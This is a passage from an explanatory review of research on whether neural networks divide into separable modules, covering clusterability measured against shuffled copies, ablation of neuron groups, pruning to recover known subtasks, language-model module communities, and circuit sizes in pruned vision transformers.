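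So the researchers distinguished two measures. Absolute clusterability is the cut itself, and a lower value means a cleaner division. Relative clusterability compares the cut with those of 50 copies of the same network, each made by shuffling the weights within every layer. A copy has as many zeros as the original and the same surviving weights, but in different places. If the network has a lower cut than all 50 copies, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 51. The copies of the networks trained on noise had an average cut of 9.33, and none of those ten networks had a lower cut than all of its own copies.

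### Layered networks

The layered networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained for 20 passes through the data, then for another 20 while pruning raised the share of zeroed weights from 50% to 90%. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Some networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one neuron. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind and includes the convolutional results discussed below.

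| Network | Cut before pruning | Its shuffled copies | Cut after pruning | Its shuffled copies | Pruned networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Layered, MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Layered, Fashion-MNIST | 9.88 | 10.08 | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Layered, Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 9.70 | 10.05 | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
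| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.67 | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 10.64 | 10.67 | 10.38 | 10.06 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

In the first row, pruning lowered the network's cut by 1.14. The cuts of the shuffled copies also fell, by 0.98, so about 86% of the drop would have appeared with the same weights in random places. The rest of the drop widened the gap between the network and its copies from 0.14 to 0.30. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap widened from 0.20 to 0.35. The effect is small but real, in that every network had a lower cut than all of its shuffled copies.

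Dropout had a larger effect, with a gap after pruning of 0.90 on MNIST and 1.02 on Fashion-MNIST. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes this as the opposite of what was expected, since dropout encourages a neuron to draw on many others in case some are dropped. It leaves the reason as an open question.

The earlier version also found some networks that split less cleanly than their shuffled copies. It used four groups and 320 shuffled copies per network, and it included layered networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that such networks classify poorly (these got 42% right). Without dropout, only one of the ten networks had a lower cut than all of its copies, and five had a higher cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower cut than all of their copies. The 2021 paper uses CIFAR-10 only for convolutional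 networks.

Penalties on weights gave confusing results. Of the methods in the study, an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, most resembles the connection cost in the evolution experiments because it applies from the start of training. If a connection cost produces modules, an L1 penalty should make networks more clusterable. On MNIST, the L1-trained networks had a cut of 10.06 after pruning, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72, so by this measure they were far less clusterable than chance. But a cut of 2.72 with twelve groups probably means that shuffling broke off small fragments, as in the failure described earlier. If so, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

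The weight-shuffling test shows that a network's division is better than its sparsity and mix of weights would produce. Both which weights survive pruning and how large they are could contribute to this advantage. To separate these effects, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights, which keeps every surviving link in place but rearranges their values. These copies had lower cuts than the fully shuffled ones, so pruning had left links in places that favour a division. The trained networks had lower cuts still, so the arrangement of the values also contributed.

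Neither kind of shuffle is a complete test. A full shuffle spreads links evenly over the neurons of a layer, but in a trained network some neurons may have many links and others few. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the modularity that a random graph reaches by chance depends on both the number of links and how evenly they are spread. A stricter test would rewire the network while keeping each neuron's number of links. The scaling in that study implies that an uneven spread lowers chance modularity, so trained networks might compare more favourably with chance under this test.

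A good relative clusterability score is weak evidence that a network's groups correspond to subtasks a person would recognise. When the researchers reduced the noise dataset to 3,000 images and trained for longer, networks without dropout memorised all the random labels. Each of the ten then had a lower cut than all its shuffled copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. That gap of 0.41 is larger than the gap on real digits. Clusterability therefore comes with learning, but what a network learns can be an arbitrary list with no meaningful subtasks.

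### Convolutional networks

Pruning most clearly failed to split the small convolutional networks, which had three layers of 64 channels. It lowered their cuts slightly but lowered those of the shuffled copies more, leaving the pruned networks less clusterable than chance.

In one case, pruning removed an existing division. Before pruning, the five networks trained on MNIST with a penalty on squared weights had an average cut of 8.05, compared with 10.25 for their copies, and each network had a lower cut than every copy. After pruning, the average was 10.75 for the networks and 9.76 for their copies, and no network had a lower cut than every copy. The same reversal occurred on Fashion-MNIST.

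The study's best result for pruning came from VGG, a much deeper convolutional network, when it was trained with dropout. Before pruning, these networks were less clusterable than their copies. After pruning, their cut was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the copies, and all five networks were more clusterable than every copy. Adding a penalty on squared weights gave a similar cut of 6.14, with four of five networks more clusterable than every copy. Without dropout, pruning barely changed the cut.

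The researchers also measured six unpruned networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each had a lower cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, so pruning is evidently not necessary for relative clusterability. VGG-16 had a cut of 7.80, against 8.21 for its shuffled copies, and ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.13, against 4.19.

ResNet-50 also shows that a statistically significant difference can be small. In a typical group, 34.4% of the weight led out of the group, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled copies. The network's cut was still about 60 standard deviations below the copies' average, because their cuts varied so little. Inception-V3 had the lowest cut of the six networks, 2.91, compared with 2.94 for its copies. Its low cut comes almost entirely from its architecture, which shuffling preserves.

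### Tasks built from separate parts

If clusterability reflects separate computations, it should increase when the task has separate parts. Filan and colleagues built datasets to check this. In the "halves" data, each input is two MNIST images squeezed side by side. In the "same" version, both images show the same digit, which the network has to identify. In the "different" version, the digits are independent, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could solve this second version by processing each side separately and combining the results at the end, much as in the retina task.

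On MNIST the prediction held. After pruning, the "different" networks had a cut of 8.46, which was 0.72 below the 9.18 of their copies, while the "same" networks had a cut of 8.92, only 0.12 below the 9.04 of theirs. On Fashion-MNIST the two gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 for "different" and 0.35 for "same", and the "different" networks had the higher absolute cut.

These numbers are hard to interpret, because a clean split into two barely changes a cut measured with twelve groups. A network with no structure has a cut of 11. If it is replaced with two structureless halves that have no links between them, the algorithm divides each half into six groups, five-sixths of each group's weight leads to other groups, and the cut is $5 + 5 = 10$. Perfect separation therefore lowers the cut by only about one point. The gap of 0.72 on MNIST might reflect a good deal of separation, or many small irregularities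 unrelated to left and right. Clune and colleagues could tell the difference because they checked whether the left and right inputs fell into different modules, but the halves experiment reports only the cuts.

Convolutional networks needed a different experimental design because they apply the same filters to both sides of an image. In the "stack" data, the two images sit on top of each other in separate input channels, like the colour layers of a photograph. After pruning, the "different" networks were somewhat more clusterable than the "same" ones, with cuts of 10.23 versus 10.35 on MNIST and 9.95 versus 10.33 on Fashion-MNIST. But no pruned network in any version was more clusterable than all its copies, so the separable task helped too little to produce a division better than chance.

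Results on another dataset contradicted the idea that different regions of a network specialise in different kinds of input. The dataset mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If regions did specialise this way, the mixture should give a lower cut than either dataset alone. Instead, the cut was 7.96 for the mixture, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. The researchers warned that the lines data was artificial and might not generalise.

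A task whose outputs share terms gave a larger gap than the halves or stack data. The network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to output 512 different polynomials in them, all sums of the same few terms, such as $x^2$ and $x^2y^2$. The pruned networks had a cut of 8.01 against 9.30. One explanation is that the network computes each term in its own group of neurons, which hundreds of outputs then use. There would then be one module per shared term instead of one per output.

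### Better than chance and still connected

A cut of 8.88 with twelve groups means that 74% of the weight attached to a typical group leads out of it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the figure is 70%, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. In Simon's nearly decomposable systems, the links between parts are weak compared with the links inside them, but here the links between parts carry more than twice as much weight as the links inside. The 2020 version of the study likewise called its trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

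A network with two clean halves would also score badly when divided into twelve groups, so twelve might be too many. Filan and colleagues also tried two groups on pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, and none of the 40 networks was more clusterable than all its copies. The MNIST networks without dropout had a cut of 0.333, and their copies had 0.330.

That value has a likely explanation. A layered network can always be cut across, between one layer and the next, instead of lengthwise into parallel parts. If the surviving weights have the same average size in every layer, cutting these networks between the first and second hidden layers gives

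$$\frac{6{,}554}{46{,}695} + \frac{6{,}554}{33{,}282} \approx 0.34,$$

where the numbers count surviving weights. Shuffling within layers leaves this cut exactly as it was, which would explain why networks and copies score the same. Two parallel halves with few links between them would have scored close to zero, and the algorithm would very probably have found them. So these classifiers almost certainly don't contain such halves.

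The cut also depends on the scale of each neuron's weights, which can change without affecting what the network computes. If a neuron's function only turns negative sums into zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves its effect on later neurons unchanged. Doing this to $h_2$ in the unpruned adder shrinks the stray weight from 0.2 to 0.02 and raises the weights from $x_3$ and $x_4$ to 10, so the cut drops from 0.065 to 0.004. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low cut, they fixed each neuron's scale so that training couldn't lower the cut by rescaling alone. Their other measurements use the trained weights without rescaling them. Shuffling doesn't correct for scale, because it moves weights between neurons and so destroys the neurons' original scales.

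Networks can divide much more cleanly without losing accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the rest. They then trained and pruned the networks as usual. On MNIST, the final cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled copies, and accuracy stayed at 98%. This fits the earlier finding by Clune and colleagues that networks can be accurate at any level of modularity. The method didn't work for convolutional networks, whose pruned versions still divided no more cleanly than their shuffled copies.

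Later work confirmed that trained image classifiers often divide into clusters better than chance, but not that those clusters are fully separate. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, again described classifiers up to ImageNet scale as often highly clusterable, and Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with shuffled weights. Yet Golechha et al. (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, found pretrained models "highly unclusterable" before adding a training loss to encourage separate clusters. Both descriptions can be right, because a network may divide better than its shuffled copies and still be far from having the disjoint clusters that Golechha and colleagues wanted to study one at a time.

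## Whether groups of connected neurons do separate jobs

Spectral clustering uses only a network's weights, so it measures structural modularity and can't show whether the groups it finds do different things. A part of the network is functionally specialised to the degree that it does one subtask and the network can do other subtasks without it.

A network can have either property without the other. The pruned adder with duplicate inputs was a case of structure without specialisation. For the opposite case, give the halves their own pairs again and change the outputs to

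$$y_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad y_2 = h_1 - h_2.$$

Each hidden neuron still adds only its own pair. But both outputs now take input from both neurons at full strength, and the best division into two groups has a normalised cut of 0.5, compared with 0.065 for the unpruned adder. Judged by its weights, this network looks much less modular, although its hidden neurons are just as specialised as before.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, say it is unclear how modules defined by wiring relate to modules defined by function. They also argue that distinct functions often have to share information, so strict boundaries in the wiring could be counterproductive.

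### Removing groups from image classifiers

Several of the researchers who had measured clusterability went on to test what the groups do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) studied trained classifiers that had not been pruned. They used spectral clustering to divide each network into 16 groups of neurons, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, and then split every group by layer, because different layers tend to represent different things. They measured two properties of each resulting group and compared them with those of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

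One property was importance, which is the drop in test accuracy when all the weights into and out of a group become zero. A group that alone performs a necessary subtask should do more damage when it goes than a random group does. The other was coherence, or whether the neurons in a group respond to the same thing. They measured coherence in three ways:

- The class range is the gap between the class that loses the most accuracy when the group is removed and the class that loses the least. A group that handles one class should have a wide range.
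- The visualisation score comes from an image that a computer adjusts to excite the group as strongly as it can. If one image can excite all the neurons strongly, they probably detect related features.
- The output entropy is how undecided the network is about the class of that image.

To combine the results for a network's $n$ groups, they turned each group's rank among its random counterparts into a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, with low values for groups that beat most of them, and computed the Fisher statistic

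$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i .$$

Groups no different from random ones give an average of 0.98. The table shows results for groups found using the weights of the whole network. The "typical group" column compares the average real group with random ones, and 1 means that removing either does equal damage.

| Network | Importance ($F$) | Importance of typical group | Class range ($F$) | Visualisation score ($F$) |
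|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 (not significant) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not reported | not reported | not reported | 1.91 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 (not significant) | not reported |

Every network tested for importance passed, and every network tested on visualisation scores passed except the small convolutional one. That network failed on visualisation scores whether neurons were grouped by weights or by correlations between activations, and whether the groups were formed across the whole network or one layer at a time. Hod and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that both measures gave evidence of specialisation in every network.

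A network can also pass this test when many of its groups matter less than random ones. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the importance statistic is well above chance, yet removing a typical group did less damage than removing random neurons. This can happen because a few very good ranks raise the Fisher statistic more than bad ranks lower it. A group whose removal does more damage than removing any of the 19 random groups adds about 3.69 to the sum, and one whose removal does less damage than any of them adds about 0.03. If half the groups were of each kind, the statistic would be 1.86. So the clustering found some unusually important groups, but the network as a whole doesn't divide into such groups. The researchers recommend using the method to pick out groups for closer study.

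Only VGG on CIFAR-10 had groups that were unusually important for particular classes. In VGG-16, the groups were less class-specific than random ones. The output entropy rarely differed from chance. Together with the visualisation scores, these results suggest that the groups detect image features that many classes use. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which sharing an intermediate result took fewer connections.

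Neurons that duplicate each other would also look coherent, and possibly important. To check this, the researchers trained VGG networks without dropout or a weight penalty, which should leave less duplication, and found that the groups still tended to be important. The check can't be used for the visualisation scores, because the published figures for these networks repeat those of the removal tests, apparently through a copying error. Zeroing a group's weights also has the same hidden-bias problem as zero ablation. Comparing with random groups, whose weights are zeroed too, corrects for some of this, but not if the real groups have unusually high average activations.

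One small demonstration gives more direct evidence of separate jobs. The researchers trained layered networks on the "halves" task with two independent digits. For each group of neurons in the first hidden layer, they drew a picture showing which pixels correlate with the neurons' activations. Almost all the groups responded mainly to one side of the image, and much more so than random groups did. So the first-layer groups seem to follow the left-right division, which the cuts alone couldn't show. The pictures don't cover the later layers, where the network has to combine the two digits.

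Casper and colleagues later wrote that image classifiers are often locally specialised as well as clusterable. The evidence supports this if it means some groups are more specialised than random sets of neurons. It doesn't identify what job any group does or show that a group can be understood without the rest of the network.

### Recovering the parts of a known task

Nobody knows the correct subtasks in a photograph classifier, so the groups of neurons can't be checked against them. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) avoided this problem by building tasks from known subtasks and testing whether pruning could recover them. Most of the tasks were Boolean functions, which use AND, OR and NOT to turn one list of zeros and ones into another. The subtasks could be input-separable, meaning they use different inputs, or reused, meaning more than one later step uses their result.

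They began with dense networks. One task resembled the adder, with two outputs that depended only on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two that depended only on $x_3$ and $x_4$. To measure how strongly an input was connected to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. Each pair of inputs had significantly stronger connections to its own outputs than to the others in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. The deeper networks still gave the right answers, so the effects of the irrelevant inputs must have been cancelling out.

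Pruning individual connections fixed this. The procedure removes a percentage of the connections, those with the smallest weights, then retrains the network in full, and repeats until accuracy no longer recovers. It then returns to the last network whose accuracy recovered and halves the percentage, continuing this way until it is removing one connection at a time. After pruning, the two pairs of inputs were clearly separate at every depth.

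Reused parts were harder. In one task, three intermediate results fed two further results, which in turn fed 16 outputs. The pruned networks usually found the two-neuron stage but spread the three-neuron stage over more neurons than it needed. The researchers suspect that early pruning takes some connections from every neuron, so that none keeps enough of them to compute a result that depends on all the inputs. Their solution was to remove whole neurons first and connections afterwards. They scored each neuron by

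$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\, a_i\right|,$$

which estimates how much the error $L$ would change if the neuron's activation $a_i$ became zero. With the spare neurons gone, the network had to reuse the ones that were left, and pruning its connections then revealed both kinds of part.

Patil and colleagues looked for modules by grouping neurons in the same layer that could reach similar sets of later neurons, then joining groups in neighbouring layers if most of their links ran between them. They tested the method on four basic tasks, using 36 networks for each, with three widths, three depths and four random starting points. The method usually succeeded when the network had more layers than the task had steps.

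It did less well in three situations:

- If few outputs used a shared part, the networks often didn't build it, perhaps because sharing then saves few connections.
- If two parts had many inputs in common, the method often merged them. Removing spare neurons made this worse, because it encouraged the parts to share the neurons between them.
- If the network had too few layers for the task, it still separated the inputs but blended the later steps into one module.

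A Boolean function can have several valid breakdowns with different numbers of steps. The breakdown that pruning reveals depends on the network's depth as well as the task, and this makes an unfamiliar network harder to study.

The researchers also tried two tasks with handwritten digits. In one, the network saw two images and had to identify both digits, with ten outputs for each. In 33 of 36 trials, pruning left two completely separate modules. The pruned classifiers of Filan and colleagues almost certainly didn't split this way, but they had to recognise only one image at a time. In the two-digit task, connections between the two sides are unnecessary, and pruning continued for as long as accuracy held up. In these 33 networks, the separation also guarantees that the modules do different jobs, since a module with no path from the second image can't compute anything about it.

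In the other task, the network had to apply three logical functions to two digits from 0 to 7. Pruning usually recovered the three output modules, and deeper networks also had separate modules for the two digit images. The middle layers almost never split into separate modules, whatever the depth. People would most want to see a division there, because these layers connect recognising the digits to reasoning about them.

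The method has a practical advantage over the learned masks of Csordás and colleagues because nobody has to specify the subtasks first. But it still uses some prior knowledge. To join two groups, the researchers required 90% of the links to run between them in the Boolean tasks and only 60% in the digit tasks. With an unfamiliar task, they would have no known answer to help them choose the threshold.

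### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

If a network is completely split into two parts with different inputs, it is clear which part does which job. Real networks are at best partly split, so we need to know how much separation is enough for the parts to do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied this in about the most favourable setting possible. They built a network from two recurrent modules of 100 neurons each, where the neurons in a module feed back into one another over several time steps. Each module received one handwritten digit, and the task required the modules to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even.

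All the connections inside a module were present, and between the modules there was a share $p$ of the possible ones. This makes modularity easy to calculate. With $n$ neurons in each module, there are $2n^2$ connections inside the modules and $2pn^2$ between them, counting both directions. The share inside is therefore $1/(1+p)$. Random placement would put half of the connections inside, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

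$Q$ therefore runs from 0 with every cross-connection present to 0.5 with none.

At $p = 0.18$, about 85% of the connections lie inside the modules, and

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.82}{1.18} \approx 0.35.$$

This is a fairly modular network by the usual standard, yet its modules showed little specialisation. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, using retraining through a narrow bottleneck, masks on the weights, and correlations between activations. The mask measure began to rise at a $Q$ of about 0.4, which corresponds to $p = 0.11$. The other two rose only when $p$ fell below about 0.01, where

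$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.99}{1.01} \approx 0.49.$$

So the modules had to be almost as separate as possible. Even at $p = 0.01$ there are 100 connections in each direction, far more than are needed to send one bit. Nothing in the training discouraged the modules from using these connections to send more information about their digits, and they apparently did so when there were more connections.

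At $p = 0.18$, about 15% of a module's connections lead out of it, whereas in the pruned classifiers of Filan and colleagues, 70% or more of a typical group's connection weight led outside the group. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because those classifiers had twelve groups and the calculation weighted each link by its strength. Still, if 15% is too much for two modules to do separate jobs even when they have different inputs and need to exchange almost no information, there is little reason to assume that a group in an ordinary classifier has a job of its own.

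### When the modules specialised

In the version published in *Nature Communications*, Béna and Goodman (2025) revised the task and examined the causes in more depth. The modules now had 25 neurons, enough to do the task with little to spare. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. It also had to give the remaining digit as a second answer, because pairs of equal digits would otherwise have made one digit the right answer more often.

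The three measures also changed. In the probing measure, the researchers froze the network and trained a small extra network to read each digit from one module's activations. In the ablation measure, the extra network read both digits from both modules, and then they switched one module off. The correlation measure compared a module's activations on pairs of inputs that had one digit in common.

Each measure gives a score $M$ for how closely a module is linked to a digit. Subtracting the score $b$ that would mean no link, and rescaling, gives

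$$\bar{M} = \frac{M - b}{1 - b}.$$

A module's specialisation is its $\bar{M}$ for one digit minus its $\bar{M}$ for the other, and the network's specialisation is half the difference between the two modules' specialisations. Suppose the probe identifies a module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 50%, where guessing would give 10%. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.44, and if the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's specialisation is 0.5. However, the probing measure shows only what information a module contains, so a module that contains information about the other digit but never uses it would score as less specialised.

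The main result held up. Specialisation was still weak at values of $Q$ above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum, on all three measures. The new experiments show that it also depended on several things besides the share of cross-connections:

- The inputs had to be distinct. When the two digits tended to be the same, the modules didn't specialise, since knowing one digit already said a lot about the other. When the modules saw letters from two separate sets, they specialised more.
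- Scarcity helped. Reducing the number of neurons in a module or the number of connections between modules increased specialisation, though how much depended on the design of the network.
- If both modules saw both images, specialisation was much lower. It did appear when the modules were so small that one alone couldn't recognise both digits.
- A narrow bottleneck after the modules increased specialisation, and so did a shared output layer. When each module had its own output and the more confident one decided, one module often took over the decisions and learned to predict both digits.

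Béna and Goodman point out that this last arrangement is arguably a division of labour too, with one module determining the answer and the other supplying context. Their measures missed it because they could detect only modules tied to different digits. A low score therefore rules out only a division by digit.

Specialisation also changed while a network was running. When the modules had many connections between them, it collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images it kept falling, because each time step brought new information that was useful to pass on. When one image appeared before the other, both modules first specialised in the visible digit, and the second module switched to its own digit once that appeared. A label such as "the module for the first digit" can therefore be correct at only some time steps. The simple classifiers in the earlier experiments don't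 have this problem, because they run through their layers once per image.

### How far the toy results carry over

Béna and Goodman's counterexample shows that structural modularity doesn't guarantee specialisation, even where specialisation should have been easy. But their threshold shouldn't be applied to other networks. With twelve equal groups instead of two, the highest possible $Q$ is 0.92, so a $Q$ of 0.49 would mean something quite different. $Q$ also doesn't depend on the size of the modules. It is the same at $p = 0.01$ for two modules of 100 neurons, which have 100 connections in each direction, as for two modules of 1,000 neurons, which have 10,000. In the 2025 experiments on networks with separate inputs and outputs, specialisation depended mainly on the number of cross-connections. If that holds more widely, a large network would need a higher $Q$ than a small one to specialise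 as much.

The toy result may also be too pessimistic. Béna and Goodman fixed the division in advance, and training had to work within it. In the classifiers that Hod and colleagues studied, the division came out of training, which might put strong links between neurons because they work together. Groups that form this way could be more specialised than imposed groups at the same level of modularity, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

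The successes of Patil and colleagues probably carry over to language models less well than their failures do. The successes involved Boolean functions, which have exact parts, and the researchers could train each network on every possible input. When the task required combining two recognised digits, the middle of the network no longer split into separate modules, even though the network was small and 98% accurate. Most of what a language model does involves combining things in this way.

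### Communities in language models

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for specialised parts in Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three language models with about 7 billion weights each. They use "module" to mean a whole weight matrix, such as one of the four that make up the attention heads in a layer, which is far coarser than a group of neurons.

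They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT list the cognitive skills that each question required, such as working memory or planning. For each set, they pruned the model to keep the weights that mattered most for those questions. A matrix's importance for the set was

$$(1 - \text{change in accuracy}) \times (\text{share of the matrix's weights that survived}).$$

For example, a matrix that kept 80% of its weights in a model that lost 10 points of accuracy would score 0.72. The researchers combined these scores with the lists of skills to find how much each matrix mattered for each skill. They then linked matrices that mattered for the same skills, linked skills that relied on the same matrices, and used a standard algorithm to divide each resulting network into communities.

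The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills. But the communities of skills didn't match the categories cognitive scientists use, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the match was between −0.05 and 0.08, and changing the amount of pruning didn't improve it.

A second experiment tested whether the communities were useful. The researchers trained the models further on questions that matched a community's skills, changing either the matrices in that community, an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, or every matrix in the model. Training the matching community changed its weights the most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training the randomly chosen matrices. Training every matrix gave the best accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models spread their skills widely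 and do not strictly specialise.

The experiment is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Further training shows where a model can learn a skill, which needn't be where the skill already is. The skill profiles are also blurred, because each is a sum over whole sets of questions, and most sets require several skills. Two skills that usually occur together, such as reasoning and problem-solving, will seem to rely on the same matrices even if the model handles them separately. And the links between matrices are based on shared importance, not actual connections, so the study can't show whether densely connected parts of a language model do separate jobs. It does make it unlikely that whole weight matrices specialize in the skills that people would name.

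## Whether different decisions use separate circuits

The previous experiments started with groups of neurons and tested what each group does. Another approach is to start with a behaviour, find its circuit, and compare it with the circuits for other behaviours. In the most thorough comparison so far, on image classifiers, pruning did not make circuits smaller or more separate.

### Size and overlap

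A behaviour is easier to study on its own if its circuit is small and shares few parts with other circuits. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of nodes two circuits share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two circuits each contain a random share $s$ of the nodes, they have about $s^2$ of the nodes in common and cover $2s - s^2$ between them, so

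$$J \approx \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

Two circuits chosen at random would have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.03 if each contained 5% of the nodes, 0.08 for 15% and 0.25 for 40%. Even two searches for the same circuit seldom return the same nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, repeated a search for the same circuits and got a Jaccard index of 0.65. An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits for two tasks could therefore be close to the highest observable value.

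A circuit's size also depends on whether one counts its nodes, its weights, or its share of the network's weights. Suppose 1,000 nodes feed another 1,000, and a circuit includes 150 nodes on each side. In a dense network, $150 \times 150 = 22{,}500$ weights connect them. If pruning removes 90% of all weights evenly, 2,250 of these are left. The circuit then has a tenth as many weights but the same 300 nodes, and it still contains 2.25% of the network's remaining weights.

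Having fewer weights makes a circuit slightly easier to study, since each node has fewer inputs to trace. But pruning evenly always has this effect, whether or not the behaviour depends on fewer parts afterwards. To find out whether pruning simplified the computation, we have to count the circuit's nodes, or compare the number of weights in the circuit with the total number that survived pruning.

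### Pruned vision transformers

Zhang made both counts in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs by cutting each one into patches and treating the patches as tokens. Wanda or magnitude pruning removed 70% or 90% of its weights. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes through the data, on either the correct labels or the unpruned model's predictions (distillation). Zhang also gave the unpruned model the same training on labels, to separate the effects of this recovery training from those of pruning, and repeated the main comparisons on an earlier model, DeiT-B.

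The table shows the results for the dense model and for two models that recovered on labels after Wanda pruning.

| | Dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average circuit, share of surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes found in at least 90% of circuits | 2.66% | 2.90% | 3.11% |
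| These common nodes relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Following the method of Filan and colleagues, Zhang calculated the modularity gap by dividing the weight graph of each MLP block into twelve groups and measuring how far its normalised cut fell below the average for shuffled copies. Pruning doubled the gap at 70% and nearly quadrupled it at 90%, while the extra training alone left it at 0.27. When Zhang kept the zeros in place in the copies and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap at 70% was 0.33. So most of the increase came from which weights pruning removed rather than from the values of those that remained.

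These gaps are still modest. Over twelve groups, a gap of 1.03 means the share of a typical group's weight that leads out of it is about 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. About two in five groups in the pruned models were tiny, together holding at most 1.5% of a block's nodes. Because each block had its own graph, the measure can't show whether groups in different blocks form larger modules.

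### Finding comparable circuits

For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision on whether a photograph belongs to that class. Zhang counted 74,160 nodes in the model, including MLP neurons, attention heads and the individual channels that carry information into and out of each block, and selected among them using a learned mask with mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues did.

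Zhang trained the masks to match the model's own decisions, not the correct labels. When Zhang trained masks on the labels instead, the circuits from a model with 90% of its weights removed recognised their classes with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself. Because those circuits were more accurate than the model, they can't be a faithful account of how it decides.

A small circuit may also just be a poor copy of the model, so the comparison needs circuits that are equally good copies. Simple agreement is a bad measure of this. If a model assigns 20 of 100 test images to a class, a circuit that never chooses the class agrees with it 80% of the time. Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

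$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_{\text{chance}}}{1 - a_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $a$ is the share of images on which circuit and model agree. The circuit that never chooses the class gets $\kappa = 0$, and a perfect copy gets 1. For each class, Zhang took the lowest $\kappa$ that any of the models' circuits reached and trimmed the other circuits down to that level. The average target was 0.69. The dense model's alligator circuit, for example, shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

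### Circuits of the same size

Circuits contained 15.6% to 15.9% of the nodes in the pruned models, depending on the amount of pruning and the type of recovery, compared with 15.0% in the dense model. This small increase was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted, and only about a third of the classes had a smaller circuit after pruning.

Extra training explains little of the growth in circuit size. In a separate comparison, extra training enlarged the dense model's circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged them most, by 2.12 points, and only 8 of the 100 classes ended up with a smaller circuit. In DeiT-B, Wanda pruning to 70% followed by training on labels enlarged circuits by 1.57 points.

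Pruning leaves circuits with far fewer weights, but only because the whole network shrinks. Their share of the surviving weights rises slightly. In the dense model, the average circuit has 22.8% of the weights. At 90% pruning, it has 24.9% of the surviving weights. That is about 2.5% of the dense model's weights, or about a ninth as many as before pruning. At 70% pruning, a circuit has about a third as many. These counts include any weight that feeds a circuit node, a looser rule than in the example with 150 nodes on each side.

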